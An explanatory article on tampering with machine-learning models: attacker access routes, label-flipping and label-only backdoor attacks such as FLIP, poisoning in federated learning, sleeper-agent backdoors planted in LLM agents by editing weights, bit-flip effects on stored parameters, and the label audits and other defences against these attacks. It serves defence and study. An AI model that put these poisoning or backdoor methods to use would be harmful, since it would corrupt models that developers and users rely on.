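# Tampering with AI models: what attackers gain from small parameter edits and from retraining on mislabelled data

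## What tampering means, who can do it and how it is measured

Model tampering means deliberately altering an AI model or its training data so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current taxonomy of the field from NIST, the United States standards agency. It dates the first attacks through training data to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

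An attacker can tamper with a model in two main ways. He can edit the numbers stored in a finished model, or he can supply bad examples so that ordinary training changes the numbers. A very small traffic-sign classifier is enough to show both.

### A classifier with 10,250 parameters

Suppose a program sorts photographs of traffic signs into ten types. Each photograph is a grid of 32 by 32 grey pixels, so the input is 1,024 numbers. The output is ten scores, one per type of sign, and the program's answer is the type with the highest score. In the simplest version, the score for sign type *k* is

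s_k = w_k · x + b_k

where x is the list of pixel values, w_k is a list of 1,024 weights (one for each pixel) and b_k is a single constant, the bias. Ten types need 10,240 weights and ten biases, which makes 10,250 numbers. These are the model's parameters. People often call all of them "weights", biases included.

*DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) introduces neural networks using an input and output of this size. A deep network stacks many such layers, applying a simple non-linear function to each layer's result before passing it to the next. Large language models have billions of parameters and a more elaborate layout but, as in smaller networks, the parameters and the structure that connects them define the network completely. Anyone who can change the parameters can therefore change the model's behaviour, within the limits of that structure.

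Training sets the parameters. A developer collects photographs and labels each one with the name of the sign it shows. The training program starts from arbitrary parameters, computes the scores for a batch of photographs, measures how far they are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Because the error is measured only against the labels, a hundred photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit" will push the parameters towards classifying such pictures as speed-limit signs.

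Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a few hundred photographs of signs from a country that the original collection left out. It takes far less computation than training from scratch but, like that training, does not check whether the labels are correct.

In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples wrong labels but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. In weight editing, the attacker changes the model's stored parameters directly, without training. The smallest possible edit is a bit flip, which changes one binary digit of one parameter from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

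### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Claims about attacks mean little without one, because a method that is trivial for someone who has the model file may be impossible for someone who can only send the model photographs.

The crudest attack is indiscriminate corruption, which makes the sign classifier worse on most inputs, so the owner will probably notice. In targeted misclassification, the attacker wants a wrong answer for one chosen photograph, or for every stop sign, and would prefer the model's other answers to stay the same. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the classic example, in which a stop sign with a yellow square on it is classified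 as a speed-limit sign.

Language models produce text and, increasingly, commands to other software, so an attacker may also want a model that gives harmful output to anyone who asks, even without a trigger.

NIST's taxonomy sorts these aims by the security property they violate. Indiscriminate corruption is an availability breakdown, because users can no longer rely on the service. Targeted misclassification and backdoors are integrity violations. Harmful output without a trigger is harder to classify. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list "misaligned outputs" under integrity, but they also have a separate category, misuse, for attackers who want to get round a developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. A model with its refusals removed could fit either category. The remaining category, privacy, covers extracting information from a model, which requires no tampering.

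Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what they can learn from using it. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Most tampering is gray-box, because anyone who downloads an open model has all of its parameters but usually not its training data. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

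An attacker needs almost no knowledge to flip labels. Vassilev and colleagues class label flipping as a simple black-box strategy and note that the amount of bad data needed depends on the attacker's aim. Degrading a model's general performance may require a large percentage of wrong labels, but several mislabelled examples can be enough to cause a wrong answer on a chosen target. Because control over labels makes targeted poisoning too easy to be an interesting research problem, most studies of it assume that the attacker can't change labels and must alter the examples instead.

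### Who can reach what

An attacker's method depends on their access. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker might have, four of which bear directly on tampering: control over the training data, control over its labels (which may be limited), control over the model's parameters, and control over the training source code. The table groups five practical routes by the access they require.

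| Route | Direct weight edits | Bad training data |
|---|---|---|
| Published model file | Yes, on any copy the attacker re-publishes | Yes, by retraining the copy first |
| Insider | Only with write access to the weights | Only with access to the data or its labels |
| Training-data supplier | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | No for the customer, yes for the operator | Yes |
| Faults in memory | Yes, but only certain bits of the running copy | No |

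An attacker has the most freedom with a published model, which he can download, alter at leisure and upload under a plausible name. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study of backdoors in AI agents, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe that people often run a modified version from a public hub instead of the original release, such as a compressed or fine-tuned copy or a merger of several models. An altered file therefore doesn't stand out. *Model Manipulation*, an assessment by the American research organisation RAND, rates direct tampering as moderately difficult and its consequences as high. It says tampering is becoming easier because open model repositories have grown and the means of checking where a model came from are weak.

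Insiders differ in what they can tamper with. An engineer who can overwrite the stored model before release can edit its weights, while a contractor who labels photographs can only mislabel them. Someone with access to the training code can change how training runs without touching a label or a finished parameter. Outsiders can also gain an insider's access. RAND lists stolen credentials and misconfigured systems among the routes, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would give the necessary access. Keeping a model in-house therefore removes the risk from public hubs but not these other risks.

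Data suppliers never touch the model, but they matter because collecting and labelling data is expensive, and Smith and Ingram note that most organisations use public or commercial datasets instead. Some suppliers cannot choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus tools decide whether to label it malicious. An attacker who cannot choose the labels has to craft examples that mislead the model even when correctly labelled, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

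What an attacker can do through a fine-tuning service depends on whether they are the customer or the operator. The customer uploads examples and the operator trains the model on them, so a malicious customer can change the model's behaviour but cannot set individual parameters to chosen values. The operator holds the weights and can do both. When a company outsources its training to a cloud provider, that provider is the operator and also controls the training code.

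Memory faults are an unusual way to edit a model's weights. In published attacks, an attacker who runs a program on the same machine disturbs the memory chips until bits flip in someone else's data. If that data is a model's parameters, the attacker can change only the bits that happen to be flippable on that hardware. The model file on disk stays intact, so checking it does not reveal that the copy in memory has been altered.

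Attacks on federated learning fall between supplying bad data and editing a model directly. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can submit any update, but the server blends it with everyone else's. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most research on poisoning models, as opposed to data, has assumed this setting. The results may not apply to an attacker who has the whole model file.

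A backdoor also needs its trigger to appear in the model's input once the model is in use. With current AI agents, the attacker doesn't always have to put it there. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who has no control over the victim's software or instructions after deployment, and their trigger can be ordinary text, such as a date, that turns up in the agent's work by itself. NIST's taxonomy is therefore too strict for these agents when it describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control over both training data and test inputs.

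### Measuring what an attack did

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, unmodified inputs. Attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Leakage is the share of ordinary inputs on which planted behaviour appears without its trigger. The share of parameters changed is the number of changed parameters divided by the total.

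None of these measures is much use alone. Suppose the sign classifier gets 970 photographs right in a test set of 1,000, with 100 of each type of sign. If an attacker makes it misread every stop sign, clean accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points, to about 87 percent, and somebody will investigate. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs showed stop signs, the same attack would lower accuracy by at most one point. An attack on a single photograph may lower it by a tenth of a point or not at all. Overall accuracy can fall by no more than the targeted cases' share of the test set, so a tester who wants to catch targeted tampering has to check accuracy for each class separately, and even that will miss an attack on one picture.

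Attack success rate alone can overstate what an attacker has achieved. A model that answers "speed limit" to everything scores 100 percent on an attack meant to turn stop signs into speed-limit signs, but it is useless. Evaluations therefore need to report clean accuracy as well and, for a backdoor, leakage.

Results also depend on what is counted. For AI agents, Zeng and colleagues count whole trajectories, which are complete records of an agent at work. An attack succeeds if the attacker's entire command appears in a triggered trajectory, and it leaks if the command appears in a trajectory without the trigger. Requiring the entire command is a stricter test than requiring one correct word. They also measure the average shift in the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which can detect a change before any answer differs.

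A report of zero leakage does not rule out a low leakage rate. If the true rate were 1 percent, a test on 300 ordinary inputs would still find no leaks about one time in twenty. An agent that runs all day will process far more than 300 inputs, so it could still leak in use.

It is tempting to treat the share of parameters changed as a measure of how serious an attack is. The sign classifier shows why that fails, in two edits:

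- Multiply all 10,250 parameters by two. Every score doubles, the highest score is still the highest, and the classifier gives the same answer as before to every photograph. Multiplying by a thousand would do no more. The model would report greater confidence, but its accuracy would not move. The edit touches 100 percent of the parameters.
- Raise the bias for "speed limit" until it exceeds any gap between scores that a photograph can produce. Every photograph is now a speed-limit sign, and clean accuracy on the balanced test set drops to 10 percent. The edit touches one parameter in 10,250, or about 0.01 percent.

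How a change affects behaviour depends on where it falls and what the rest of the network does with it, so neither the number of changed parameters nor the size of the change predicts the effect. In real models too, flipping a single bit can wreck the model if that bit helps set a number's order of magnitude, while routine fine-tuning may shift nearly every parameter a little and leave most answers unchanged.

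Published counts also come in different units. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, but each neuron in their construction has three lists of weights, each as long as the model's internal representation of a word. The edit is still tiny next to billions of parameters, but it is much larger than one bit. Counts of neurons and counts of parameters should therefore not go into the same column of a comparison.

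### Real incidents and demonstrations

Nearly everything known about tampering comes from researchers attacking their own copies of models. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to mount in practice, because it requires some control over training, but they list three cases. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. And someone submitted many near-identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, so that it would misclassify the whole family. In each case the operator kept updating a released system with material from the public, so the attackers didn't need to break in, and they edited no weights.

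Criminals also plant malware in model files, which is easy to confuse with the tampering described here. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, and that others were still turning up a year later. These files exploited a storage format that can run a program when someone opens the file. That program causes the harm, and the model's parameters may be sound. A scanner that looks for hidden code can catch such a file, but it will find nothing in a model whose parameters someone has edited, because edited parameters are still only numbers.

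The best-documented case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance then sued the intern, a doctoral student. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with code in a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy about how it had allocated resources. It asked the court in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the alleged tampering as a deliberate attack on the infrastructure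 for training a large language model.

The amount of damage the intern did is disputed. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) puts it at $10 million. ByteDance said that claims that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, and that its official projects had not suffered. A company has reasons to understate such a loss in public and to overstate it in court, so the sum in the lawsuit is better evidence of what ByteDance thought it could claim than of what it lost. The account of motive and method is also one party's allegation. The company declined to comment on the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024).

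Even on ByteDance's own account, this was sabotage through code, which falls under source code control in NIST's list. The case shows that a junior employee's access can be enough to disrupt training, but it is not evidence that anyone has flipped labels or edited a finished model's weights to do harm.

The evidence for edited weights comes from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues describe how, in 2023, the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to assert one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This proved that someone could distribute an edited model through a public hub, but the upload was itself a demonstration. So is Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique that Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026. Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights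 could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* both report that Microsoft had not observed attackers using it.

It is unclear how reassuring that is. A well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests, so a successful one might leave nothing for Microsoft to observe. But attackers who can already use a malicious file to get malware onto a machine have little need for such a subtle method. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified preparation but that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence".

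## Retraining on wrong labels

The damage that label flipping does depends more on which labels change than on how many.

### One wrong label, one training step

Classifiers like the ten-sign one usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The training program then measures error with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the class on the label. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the labelled class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Differentiating it gives the effect of one training step on the weights for class *k*:

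w_k ← w_k + η (t_k − p_k) x

Here η is the learning rate, a small constant, and t_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Each step adds a fraction of the photograph x to the labelled class's weights and subtracts fractions of it from the other classes' weights.

Suppose x shows a stop sign, and the model currently assigns a probability of 0.90 to "stop", 0.06 to "speed limit" and 0.04 to the rest. With the correct label, the step adds 0.10ηx to the "stop" weights and subtracts 0.06ηx from the "speed limit" weights. With the label "speed limit", the step subtracts 0.90ηx from the "stop" weights and adds 0.94ηx to the "speed limit" weights. The wrong label reverses the direction of both changes and makes the change to the "stop" weights nine times as large. This change grows with the probability the model already assigns to the correct label.

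During retraining, correct labels counteract wrong ones. A set of nearly identical stop-sign photographs might have a share q labelled "speed limit". If the model gives "stop" a probability p, the correct labels push the "stop" weights up in proportion to (1 − q)(1 − p), and the wrong ones push them down in proportion to qp. These effects cancel when p = 1 − q, so the model's probabilities come to match the mix of labels, and it keeps answering "stop" until some other label becomes more common than the right one. That happens once q passes 50 percent if every wrong label is "speed limit", or 90 percent if the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other signs.

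These thresholds are rough, because real photographs differ from one another and a large network can memorise odd cases, but they still explain most of the experiments.

### Random flips

Deep networks can learn from data in which nearly all the labels are random, as Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept a clean training set and added copies of its images with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network classified 91 percent of test images correctly after training with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one. At that ratio, about 11 labels in 101 are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a much deeper network reached 85 percent with ten randomly labelled images for every clean one.

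They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong answers, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. This is expected if each training example pushes the model towards its label, so that the most frequent label prevails.

These results are less reassuring about an attacker than they look. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong examples but kept every clean one, whereas an attacker who flips a label also removes a correct example. They found that losing correct examples hurts more than gaining wrong ones. The network also needed enough clean data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. They also retuned the learning rate for each noise level, which an owner who doesn't know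 about the noise has no reason to do. Finally, they were studying accidental errors and assumed that nobody was choosing them.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested label flipping as an attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They added mislabelled examples equal to 3 percent of the training set and compared the effect with that of their own method, which leaves labels unchanged and computes harmful changes to the images.

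| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Points lost to flipped labels | Points lost to altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Logistic regression is the same kind of single-layer model as the sign classifier, and flipped labels hurt it thirty times as much as they hurt the three-layer network. The neural networks never lost more than half a point. The altered images did far more harm, but computing them for ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, took 162 hours, while flipping labels takes no computation.

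Lu and colleagues also report that adding as many flipped examples as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. This is odd because their flipping rule relabels each digit as one fixed other digit, so at that ratio each digit should have roughly as many wrong labels as right ones. Rolnick and colleagues saw performance break down at about that point. The wrong labels in Lu and colleagues' run may have been more scattered than the rule implies, which would explain the result. I would be wary of citing it as proof that networks can tolerate any amount of flipping.

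Random label flips that lower accuracy by a twentieth of a point gain the attacker almost nothing. Neither overall accuracy nor per-class error would reveal them, but someone checking the labels against the pictures would find them easily enough.

### Flips chosen to do harm

An attacker can do more damage by picking the labels carefully. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe one such attack in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. Each training step averages the updates from a batch of examples. For every example the attacker controls, the attack finds the label that would turn this average furthest against the direction that honest data would give. It then changes the labels with the largest effect, up to a fixed limit. They prove that this choice obstructs training the most for a single step of a linear classifier with simple averaging, though not for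 a whole training run.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipping chosen labels generally lowered accuracy more than flipping the same number at random. In one set of tests, the smallest limit on flips was 5 percent of the labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report a "measurable drop" for small limits, which does not show that 5 percent is enough to break a model. Accuracy fell close to the level of guessing in an easier case, a logistic regression with two classes, when the attacker could write to somewhat less than a quarter of the data.

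For the same total number of flipped labels, an attacker did more harm by flipping a few labels in each of many parts of the data than by flipping most of the labels in one part, because a larger pool contains more examples worth flipping. A compromised labelling tool is therefore more useful to an attacker than one dishonest annotator.

The attacker in these experiments is very strong in one respect, because he sees the model's current parameters and chooses new labels at every step, for 200 passes through the data. A labelling contractor delivers labels only once, usually before training starts. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that a less informed attacker could practise on his own model, but they expect this attack to be weaker. The models are also small, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that single-layer models are unusually fragile.

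This attack aims to lower overall accuracy, so measuring accuracy would reveal it. Finding the cause is harder, because if the attacker changes labels only as each batch goes into training, the stored label file may contain no wrong labels.

### Bad data and bad updates in federated learning

A dishonest participant in federated learning can either follow the training procedure with wrong labels or invent an update. Inventing one gives the participant much more freedom. If the server simply averages 100 updates, a participant who multiplies a chosen change by 100 adds the whole change to the shared model. Training on wrong labels limits the size of each change. In the sign classifier's update rule, t_k − p_k always lies between −1 and 1, so no single photograph can move a class's weights by more than its pixel values times the learning rate.

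Servers can limit the effect of extreme updates by replacing the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values (10 percent at each end in these tests) before averaging. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested both defences against their chosen flips and against Little Is Enough, an established attack that fabricates updates close enough to the honest ones to avoid detection. The tests used 100 participants with 16 examples each per round. On a two-layer network, the chosen flips did almost as much harm as the fabricated updates, and random flips did consistently less.

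The paper's explanation is that a flipped label still produces an update from a real picture and a permitted label, so the update does not look like an outlier. In a separate check, the attacker's updates were on average between 0.04 and 2.8 percent larger than honest ones, so a server that caps the size of updates would have no reason to treat them differently.

The comparison makes label flipping look slightly more effective than it is. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi match the two attacks by setting the share of labels changed equal to the share of dishonest participants. An attacker who changes 5 percent of all labels by flipping a quarter of those he controls therefore has a fifth of the data, while the attacker he is compared with has only five participants out of 100. Little Is Enough is also restrained by design, so the result does not show that wrong labels can match an attacker who sends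 whatever he likes to a server that takes a plain average.

In federated learning, a server that keeps a test set can detect the damage as a drop in overall or per-class accuracy. It can't check the labels, because the training data never leaves the participants.

### Swapping two classes

Replacing one class with another takes no optimisation. To test a watermark meant to detect altered parameters, Abuadbba and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on GTSRB, a public collection of European traffic signs, and continued training it with the labels "Stop" and "Speed limit (80 km/h)" swapped. After one batch of mislabelled data, accuracy had slipped only from 98.60 to 98.58 percent, and the model mistook neither sign for the other. By the end of the retraining, it classified 99.26 percent of stop signs as 80 km/h speed limits and 98.57 percent of 80 km/h signs as stop signs, and overall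 accuracy had fallen to 91.13 percent.

It is unclear how long the retraining took. The description of the experiment gives one extra epoch (one pass through the training data), but the table of results gives five. Either would take little compute compared with training from scratch, but the discrepancy matters to anyone citing the experiment for how quickly a swap takes effect.

The attacker relabelled two whole classes, including every stop sign in the new data, so q was 100 percent for both classes and there were no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. The swap's success is therefore unsurprising, and describing this as a few wrong labels would be misleading.

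Accuracy fell by 7.47 points, which is more than swapping two classes of average size could cause. If all of the roughly 42 classes were equally common, the two swapped classes would make up 4.8 percent of the test set, so misclassifying every image in them would lower accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Either these signs are more common than average or the retraining damaged other classes too.

The swap seems to explain nearly all of the fall in accuracy, but the retraining also seems to have spoiled some other answers. Abuadbba and colleagues don't give the number of test images per class, so this estimate assumes a test set of 12,630 images with 270 stop signs and 630 speed limit 80 signs. Those counts fit well, since 268 of 270 is 99.26 percent and 621 of 630 is 98.57 percent. The swap would then account for 889 new errors, or 7.04 points. The two classes together would make up 7.13 percent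 of the test set, so even if the model had got every one of them wrong, about 0.3 points of the fall, or at least 40 or so errors, would have to come from other signs.

A drop of seven points would worry most owners, and a per-class test would show what had happened, but both checks need a test set with correct labels. If the test photographs went through the same compromised labelling process, the swapped model would appear to work normally. A person who looked at a handful of training photographs marked "Stop" would see the problem immediately. An automatic audit that looks for labels that differ from those of similar pictures could miss it, because all the similar pictures carry the same wrong label.

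### Why a rare class can fail unnoticed

The arithmetic behind that check is general. Let b_c be the share of the test set in class *c*, and a_c the model's accuracy on that class. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum

A = Σ_c b_c a_c

If an attack lowers accuracy on one class from a to a′ and leaves the others alone, only that class's term in the sum changes, so overall accuracy falls by b(a − a′). Since a can't exceed 1 and a′ can't be below 0, the fall is at most b. It can be larger if the attack also lowers accuracy on other classes. On the assumed counts, the traffic-sign model's accuracy fell by slightly more than its two classes' combined share because retraining also affected other signs.

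Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, uses this bound to argue that overall accuracy is useless for detecting attacks on rare classes. His data are about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4 percent and trucks 2.7 percent. He relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, half a percent of the dataset, and trained a small network. It classified 95.7 percent of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6 percent with and without the attack.

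The bound allows that result, but if the clean model recognised trucks and the poisoned one missed 95.7 percent of them, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points (95.7 percent of 2.7), and it did not fall at all. Dahme argues that a loss of this size is smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs, but he gives no figure for that variation, and it would be quite a coincidence if it hid the loss completely across three runs.

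A likelier explanation is that the clean model was already bad at trucks. A program that answered "car" to everything would score 84.4 percent on this data and would also "succeed" on every truck with no attack, and the trained model beats it by only 3.2 points. The pattern of results points the same way:

- Relabelling 48, 96 and 192 recordings gave success rates of 95.7, 94.9 and 95.7 percent. An attack normally works better as the dose rises, and this one had no visible dose effect.
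- There were only about 182 truck recordings in the training data, so nobody could have relabelled 192 of them.
- Even after 48 flips, about 74 percent of the training trucks still had the correct label. By the balance of pushes, that should leave "truck" as the likeliest answer for anything that clearly sounds like one.

However, Dahme lists the clean model's rate of mistaking trucks for cars as "≈0%". Both could be true if the clean model mistook trucks for buses or trams, or if some other class happened to improve by the right amount. Dahme doesn't give the clean model's accuracy on trucks, and without it the experiment is weak evidence that 48 labels are enough, although the bound is sound.

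Dahme recommends per-class scores, which would expose the failure if somebody compared them with scores from a clean run. These scores are less reliable for rare classes. One of his rates, 94.87 percent, matches 37 out of 39, which suggests that the test set held 39 trucks. With so few, a moderate rise in errors is hard to tell from chance, though a collapse would still be clear. Manually checking the labels on truck-like recordings would work better here, since about a quarter of the truck recordings in the training data were mislabelled. A random sample of the whole dataset would probably miss them, as only one recording in 200 was affected.

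### A backdoor made only of labels

Flipping labels can do more than make a model worse or cause it to confuse two classes. Jha, Hayase and Oh showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) that it can also plant a backdoor. Backdoor attacks usually add a trigger to some of the training images so that the model learns to respond to it. Their method, FLIP, changes only the labels, so the trigger never appears during the victim's training.

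Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, describe how it works. The attacker first makes a private copy of the dataset with an ordinary backdoor in it, trigger and all, and trains models on that copy, recording how their parameters move. He then goes back to the clean images and searches for labels that would push a new model along the same path. At this stage the labels are "soft", meaning that an image can be partly truck and partly deer. Finally he turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. For each image he computes

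score = (highest value given to any wrong class) − (value given to the correct class)

and relabels the images with the highest scores, giving each one its highest-valued wrong class.

The update rule for the sign classifier suggests why such labels might exist. A picture's label determines how much of that picture is added to each class's weights. By choosing labels for 50,000 pictures, an attacker can choose among a huge number of sums of ordinary pictures, and some of those sums will resemble the change that pictures with the trigger would have caused. A deep network is more complicated, but the attacker exploits the same freedom to choose among many possible weight changes.

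On CIFAR-10, Dey and Islam changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels, or 3 percent. When they added the trigger, a faint ripple across the image, a ResNet-32 trained on these labels classified 99.7 percent of test trucks as deer. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6 to 89.5 percent. These figures closely match Jha and colleagues' published results. Dey and Islam could not reproduce the result for a different trigger, a small bright patch in the corner. Its success rate was 32.4 percent in a single run, compared with 99.9 percent in the original paper. The attack's success can therefore depend heavily on the trigger and the set-up.

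Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on three image datasets and four network designs, and report that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact design, training settings or dataset. A variant that keeps the soft labels is even stronger. This matters for distillation, a common practice in which a developer trains a small model on the probabilities a larger one produces, because whoever runs the larger model controls the labels.

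FLIP gives an attacker far more than random flips do when a similar share of labels is changed. In the networks that Lu and colleagues tested, randomly flipping three percent of labels lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and gave the attacker nothing else. With FLIP, changing a similar share lowered accuracy by three points and gave the attacker almost complete control over one class whenever the trigger was present.

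Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoned labels. A developer with a clean run for comparison could see the three-point drop, but one who has only trained on the poisoned labels has no reason to find 89.5 percent suspicious. Per-class error on ordinary test images can show which classes lost accuracy, but it can't reveal the backdoor, because none of the images contains the trigger. The remaining option is to inspect the labels themselves.

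### Auditing the labels

A manual check is more likely to catch the attack than the 3 percent figure suggests, because the wrong labels are concentrated in one class. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about a quarter of all trucks had a wrong label, most of them "deer". A sample of twenty truck pictures would be expected to include about five mislabelled ones. An auditor starts from the labels and doesn't know which class to check, but roughly one in five images labelled "deer" would be wrong, which is still easy to notice.

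Larger datasets need automatic label sanitisation, which means deleting or correcting suspicious labels before training. One approach is to delete the examples with the highest loss. In the earlier example, the correct label on the stop sign gives a loss of about 0.1 and the wrong label about 2.8, but this gap shrinks as the model learns to predict the wrong labels. Lu and colleagues tested the approach against their altered images. Deleting the 3 percent of examples with the highest loss changed the damage by 0.01 points on both MNIST neural networks. Those images had correct labels, so the result doesn't show how well the approach handles flipped labels.

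Another approach compares each example with its neighbours. The audit turns every image into a list of features, finds the most similar images, and counts how many of them have a different label. Dey and Islam asked where those features should come from. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the audit ranks a randomly chosen flipped example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an attack that turned dogs into cats, they ran the same neighbour check on three sets of features:

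- features from the model trained on the poisoned labels: 0.546
- features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the dataset's labels: 0.967
- features from the victim's own design trained on clean labels: 0.995

The last of these is only a control, because a defender with clean labels would not need an audit. It shows that the victim's design can produce good features and that fitting the flipped labels spoils them. As the model learns to call certain dogs cats, its features for those dogs become similar to its features for cats, so the wrong labels no longer look out of place. Several well-known defences look for poison in these features.

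Dey and Islam retrained the model each time to check whether finding flipped labels had made it safer. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, cut the success of the truck-to-deer attack to about 1 percent, with clean accuracy at 90.9 percent, but it deleted 20 percent of every class. An audit based on DINOv2 features, which compares each image with the average of its class, deleted 6 percent of the data and did better on both measures. About a quarter of the attack survived on three other pairs of classes, all easier to confuse. A dog labelled "cat", for example, is harder for a person or a program to spot than a truck labelled "deer".

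A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. On two of the four pairs a rival method, Confident Learning, had the higher AUROC, yet on dogs and cats it left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place. Deleting more examples eventually stopped helping. When Dey and Islam let the attacker use the audit's code to choose flips it would miss, the class-average audit, which had done best, failed first. All of these results come from one dataset of small photographs and one network design, so the percentages may not carry over to other data.

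Dahme proposes a simpler defence against labels being changed between labelling and training. When the annotators finish, the owner computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set of labels, signs it, and refuses to train if the fingerprint has changed. Even a single flipped label would stop the run, but the check can't detect wrong labels from the annotators themselves.

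## Breaking a model by changing a few parameters

Correct labels can offset wrong ones in training, but nothing similar offsets a wrong parameter in a stored model. The program that runs the model multiplies by whatever number is in memory, and one wrong bit can make that number more than 10^38 times too large.

### Why some bits matter more than others

Most models store their parameters as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The 32-bit format has one sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 bits for a fraction m. Together they stand for

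(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2^23)

The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so it has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first bit of e gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the sign bit of 0.5 instead gives −0.5, and flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, and nearly all trained weights lie in that range. Flipping this bit to 1 multiplies most of them by 2^128, while weights of size 1 or more become infinity or "NaN", the code for "not a number". Many models use 16-bit formats instead. The bfloat16 format also has eight exponent bits, so the same increase is possible. FP16 has only five, so the increase is smaller, and 0.5 becomes 32,768.

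Developers often save memory through quantisation, which converts weights to 8-bit integers and keeps a scale factor that turns them back into approximate weights. The top bit of such an integer counts as −128, and the others count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 3 is 00000011, and flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. A single flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, which limits the damage, but often not enough to keep the model working.

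### How one bad number spreads

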